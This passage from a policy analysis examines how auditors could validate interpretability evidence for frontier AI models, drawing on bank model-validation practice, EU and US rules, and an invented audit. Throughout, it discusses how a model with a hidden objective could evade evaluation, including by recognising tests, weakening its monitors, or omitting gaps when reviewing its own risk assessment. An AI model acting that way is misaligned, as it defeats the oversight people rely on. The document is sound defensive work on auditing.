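The code requires both the developer's own staff and independent outsiders to evaluate a model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified outside evaluators and found none. A developer that finds none must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

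The exemption for similar models is poorly suited to claims about a model's inner workings. It requires that the new model score no higher than the earlier one on benchmarks and have no known differences that would increase the risk. Models with matching test results can still work differently, as the three credit models compared earlier do. A model with a hidden objective that left its benchmark scores unchanged could therefore escape outside evaluation, because nobody would know about the difference.

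Evaluators who are admitted can have deep access. The European Commission's text covers activations, gradients, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, all "as appropriate". It also covers computing power and enough time, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days. Those terms would let an outsider check a surrogate properly, but "as appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the developer may weigh the security risks of deeper access. The code also asks for evaluators with expertise in the risk and experience of model evaluations. Someone could meet that standard without having trained a sparse autoencoder, and would then struggle to challenge a developer's interpretability team.

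Access after release is narrower. Outside researchers who monitor a model on the market should be able to use it, read its written reasoning and test a version with fewer safeguards, but activations are not on the list, so these researchers could not rerun a tool that reads them.

Developers also have to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaves in 1% of cases, five samples have only a 5% chance of including any misbehavior, though the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples would also help auditors judge interpretability evidence. Developers tend to publish the attribution graphs that worked, and a random selection would show how often the method fails.

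### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. Under that approach, a company can choose to offer interpretability evidence, and officials must then judge its value. According to the report, SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York (the RAISE Act), so companies probably have the same freedom there.

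The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) describes four layers of oversight that include internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

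Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, has proposed something more demanding. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" to rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. Audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a developer may use its strongest model for months before anyone else sees it. The proposal grades audits by "AI Assurance Levels". Fortune (2026) reports that Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like AI companies' existing external evaluations. An auditor with access only to outputs could not validate a replacement model, so interpretability evidence makes sense only when auditors have deeper access.

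Developers have been more guarded. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, add independence and complement internal safety processes, but do not replace those processes.

In November 2026, Amodei went further than the forum in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it, and he proposes legislation built on five principles. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that these include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, government power to block unacceptable models, and embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls. Employees on Anthropic's interpretability team can run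 its tools on Claude's activations, and embedded evaluators would have what a validator needs if they could do the same.

| Rule or proposal | Outside checks | Interpretability evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Optional; written reasoning is the only example |
| SB 53 | Government verifies companies' claims | Left to the company |
| RAISE Act | Similar approach to SB 53 | Probably left to the company |
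| Brundage and colleagues | Audits with deep access | Not part of the definition, but the access would allow it |
| Amodei | Mandatory testing and embedded evaluators | Important to the argument, but not one of the five principles |

None of these texts appears to make interpretability evidence a condition of releasing a model, or to set a minimum standard for it. In the terms used earlier for credit models, the EU code comes closest to allowing a method if someone validates it, because it requires evaluations to be accurate and reproducible, whatever technique they use. This requirement does not amount to regulatory approval of attribution graphs or activation-to-text tools.

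### How Anthropic has used it

When Anthropic used its activation-to-text tool in pre-release audits, outsiders could read what the company published about the results and judge whether the reasoning made sense. They could not rerun the tool, draw their own sample of transcripts or count how many descriptions were false, because they did not have Claude's activations. A bank is in much the same position when a vendor gives it a SHAP chart but no code or data.

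The structure of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is a better model for auditors. It divides the risk from misaligned models into separate claims, each with a stated degree of confidence. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which is close to claiming that the models have no dangerous hidden objective. Anthropic gives four arguments for it:

- experience with earlier Claude models makes such misalignment unlikely;
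- experience with deliberately adversarial training makes it somewhat unlikely;
- the training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it;
- the alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

Anthropic is more confident in the conclusion than in any one argument for it, which is reasonable if the arguments can fail independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessment has a 30% chance of missing a serious hidden objective. Two independent assessments would both miss it only 9% of the time. But if the model hides its objective when it recognises a test, both could fail for the same reason, and the chance would stay near 30%. The argument from earlier models could have the same weakness, since Anthropic learned about those models partly by testing them. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic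 believes. An auditor should ask which of the four arguments would still hold if it were.

The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review may catch mistakes, but it cannot count as independent validation, because a model with a hidden objective might omit the gap in the assessment that concealed that objective.

A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low previously. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The model's behavior therefore changed the company's judgment, much as unexpected defaults would change a bank's view of a credit model whose SHAP charts looked fine. METR's findings on automated AI research were consistent with Anthropic's, but that agreement concerns what the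 model can do and doesn't support claims about its goals.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the next system card, covers another METR report on capabilities and an alignment risk assessment written as an update to the previous one. Updates save work, but an auditor has to find out which evidence is new. A surrogate fitted to one version of a model does not describe the next, as with a retrained credit model.

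### What auditors can take from banking

The American Banker article and Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework disagree about how well bank rules suit language models. Neither discusses interpretability evidence in frontier audits, and no one appears to have compared bank rules with that use of evidence in detail. The summary's milder view, that the principles can help if banks adapt them, seems right for how validators question a model, but it does not hold for some of the data they use to get answers.

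A bank validates a model for a stated use, and an auditor should likewise start by having the developer state its claim precisely. No set of tests could establish that "the model has no hidden objective", because that claim covers every possible aim in every possible situation. A narrower claim might be that, on coding tasks with access to the company's servers, this version of the model does not weaken the systems that monitor it to serve a goal that nobody gave it. An auditor can at least describe what evidence would count against this narrower claim.

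An explanation also depends on the reference population. In lending, a different comparison group can change the main reason for the same refusal. For a language model, the equivalent choice is which prompts the developer used, and it matters just as much. Anthropic's tool detected evaluation awareness far more often on a coding benchmark than in ordinary Claude.ai conversations. A developer that sampled only ordinary conversations could truthfully report that its model almost never seemed to notice a test. A steering pattern for "this is a test" also depends on which prompts the researchers subtract as a baseline.

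The auditor then needs to know how closely the surrogate matches the model on the prompts that bear on the claim. For a lender, these are the refused applicants, and for a claim about hidden objectives, they are situations in which the model could gain something by deceiving people. The developer should also say whether it measured agreement before or after adding corrections for the surrogate's errors, since the corrections guarantee a match.

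AI audits can adopt independent validation of the method almost unchanged. Like the auto lenders' methods for selecting reasons, an interpretability method needs validation even if nobody has reported a mistake. The auditor could test it on an untrained copy of the model, and then on model organisms to see how often it finds the planted objectives. Intervention tests should use random features as a benchmark, as the FinRegLab study did with random inputs.

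Banks also separate the people who check a model from those who profit from it. Similarly, under the EU code, a developer can meet its duty to assign responsibilities by, among other things, giving risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or product development. That helps, but the executive still works for the developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

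Finally, the developer and auditor should agree beforehand on what happens if the method fails validation. Otherwise the developer can leave the failed surrogate out of its report, and readers will never learn that it existed. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring developers to explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable, name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and update their report if one of them occurs. For a developer that relies on a surrogate, one such condition could be that the surrogate's match with the model falls below an agreed level.

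### Where the comparison fails

Credit models have a fixed list of inputs, and a validator can change each one and see how the output changes. A language model accepts any text, and an agent also reads files, websites and messages from other agents. Nobody can draw a representative sample of future prompts the way a bank can sample its applicants, because users and other software keep producing new ones.

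The decision is also harder to define for an agent. A lender approves or refuses a loan, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and an early one that looks harmless may matter most. Small errors in a surrogate accumulate over those steps. If the surrogate matches the agent at each step with 98% probability, and the errors are independent, it will match an entire 100-step sequence only 13% of the time. A developer that reported the 98% would be accurately describing single steps when the audit needs a figure for the whole sequence.

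A lender eventually learns which of its approved borrowers repaid. AI developers have no similar record of which models had hidden objectives. They have incident reports and monitoring data, but a long period without an incident could mean that the model is safe, that it has had no opportunity to do harm, or that nobody noticed the harm. Bank validators can use repayment data to compensate for a poor explanation. Frontier AI auditors can't rely on outcome data to the same extent, so they need the explanation more but have less evidence to check it against.

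A frontier model, unlike a credit model, might behave differently when it is being tested, which weakens every test of its behaviour. This is the best argument for interpretability evidence, since a tool that reads activations could reveal that the model has recognised the test. But it helps only if the tool works on models that are trying to appear safe. The EU code calls for developers to describe the limits of their safeguards, such as the possibility that training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes later instances harder to identify. If a developer trains against whatever its monitor flags, the monitor may stop flagging the problem even though it remains. Auditors should therefore ask whether the developer used the tool's results in training.

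Auditors of frontier models also have little time. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Mowshowitz was reviewing the one for Mythos 5.2 by 11 November. By contrast, a bank that validated a model once a year under the 2011 guidance was usually still using it when the validators finished. Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

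The acceptable amount of error also depends on the claim. A surrogate that is usually right can help people decide what to investigate, but a single exception disproves a claim that something is absent.

### An invented audit

The following case is invented. A developer uses a model as a coding agent on its own servers and claims that the model has no hidden objective. Its evidence comes from a surrogate, a replacement model like those described earlier. On ordinary prompts, the surrogate and the model agree on the most likely next token 90% of the time. The claim rests on 200 other prompts, in which the agent could benefit from deceiving its supervisors, and on these the two agree only 40% of the time. The developer has also used the surrogate to predict the effects of 30 interventions on the model, and all 30 predictions were correct.

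The auditor should first separate the agreement figure for ordinary prompts from the figure for important ones. If the developer tested 1,800 ordinary prompts, the surrogate matched the model on 1,620 of them (90%), but on only 80 of the 200 important ones (40%). The combined figure is 1,700 out of 2,000, or 85%, which sounds respectable but hides the low agreement on important prompts.

The surrogate predicts the wrong output on 120 of the 200 prompts. Some of these differences may be trivial, such as "Sure" instead of "Certainly", so the auditor should read all 120 and count those in which the model would take a different action. Even if there were only 20, the surrogate would be wrong about what the agent does in a tenth of the situations that matter. The 80 matches need checking too, because the surrogate could reach the same token for different reasons. A claim of absence needs much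 more than 40% agreement, even though 40% is far better than chance with thousands of possible tokens.

#### What 30 successes are worth

The interventions are better evidence, because the original model produced the results. Let *p* be the rate at which the surrogate's predictions fail. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

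$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 30 tests, the approximation gives a bound of 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. A surrogate whose predictions failed 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of passing all 30 tests. The developer would need about 300 tests without a failure to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. A single failure among the 30 would raise the bound to about 15%.

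These figures depend on how the developer chose the tests. If the developer wrote three scenarios and reworded each one ten times, and the rewordings always behave alike, it has in effect run three tests, and the exact bound is 63%. If it drew all 30 from the 80 prompts on which the surrogate already matched the model, the results are not evidence about the other 120. The developer should also have recorded its predictions before running the tests, and they should have been specific, since "the output will change" is easy to get right. Ideally, the auditor would choose a fresh set of prompts at random from the 200 and watch the developer run them.

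Most importantly, the 10% is an upper limit on how often the surrogate's predictions fail in this kind of test, not the probability that the model has a hidden objective. All 30 predictions could be correct even if a hidden objective operates through a part of the model that the surrogate does not cover, such as the attention component.

To connect the tests with the claim, the auditor needs to know how often the method finds an objective when there is one. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has one. In Anthropic's experiment, the best detection rate without the training data was 15% of planted objectives. If this developer's method matched that rate and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the chance only to 4.3%. If the method found 90% of planted objectives, finding nothing would lower it to 0.5%. The developer has not measured its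 method's detection rate, and that is a bigger gap than the small number of interventions.

#### A finding the auditor could sign

> The developer claims that this version of its coding agent has no hidden objective, but the evidence does not establish this. The surrogate's most likely next token matched the model's on 90% of ordinary prompts but on only 40% of the 200 prompts used to support the claim, so the auditor does not accept the surrogate as an explanation of the model's behaviour on those 200 prompts. The developer correctly predicted the results of 30 interventions. If the tests were independent and representative of the interventions the developer describes, its predictions fail in no more than about 10% of such cases, with 95% confidence. This supports its account of the features it tested. The auditor found no evidence of a hidden objective, but the developer has not shown how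 often its method would find one. This finding covers only the version, tools and permissions that the auditor examined.

The developer will probably want a shorter version for its system card, such as "independent auditors found no evidence of a hidden objective". That would be true but would omit what a reader needs to interpret it, so the contract should let the auditor publish the whole finding. The EU code already expects outside evaluators to keep control over publishing their results, within confidentiality limits.

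The finding does not establish whether the model has a hidden objective, whether it recognised the 200 prompts as tests, or how it would behave with more permissions or over longer tasks. It also does not settle whether the developer may keep using the model, which depends on the other safeguards. It could be reasonable to let the agent write code that a person reviews, but not to let it change the monitoring software. Before asking for more permissions, the developer could plant objectives in copies of the model and report how many its method finds, then either improve the surrogate on the 120 prompts where it failed or stop citing it.
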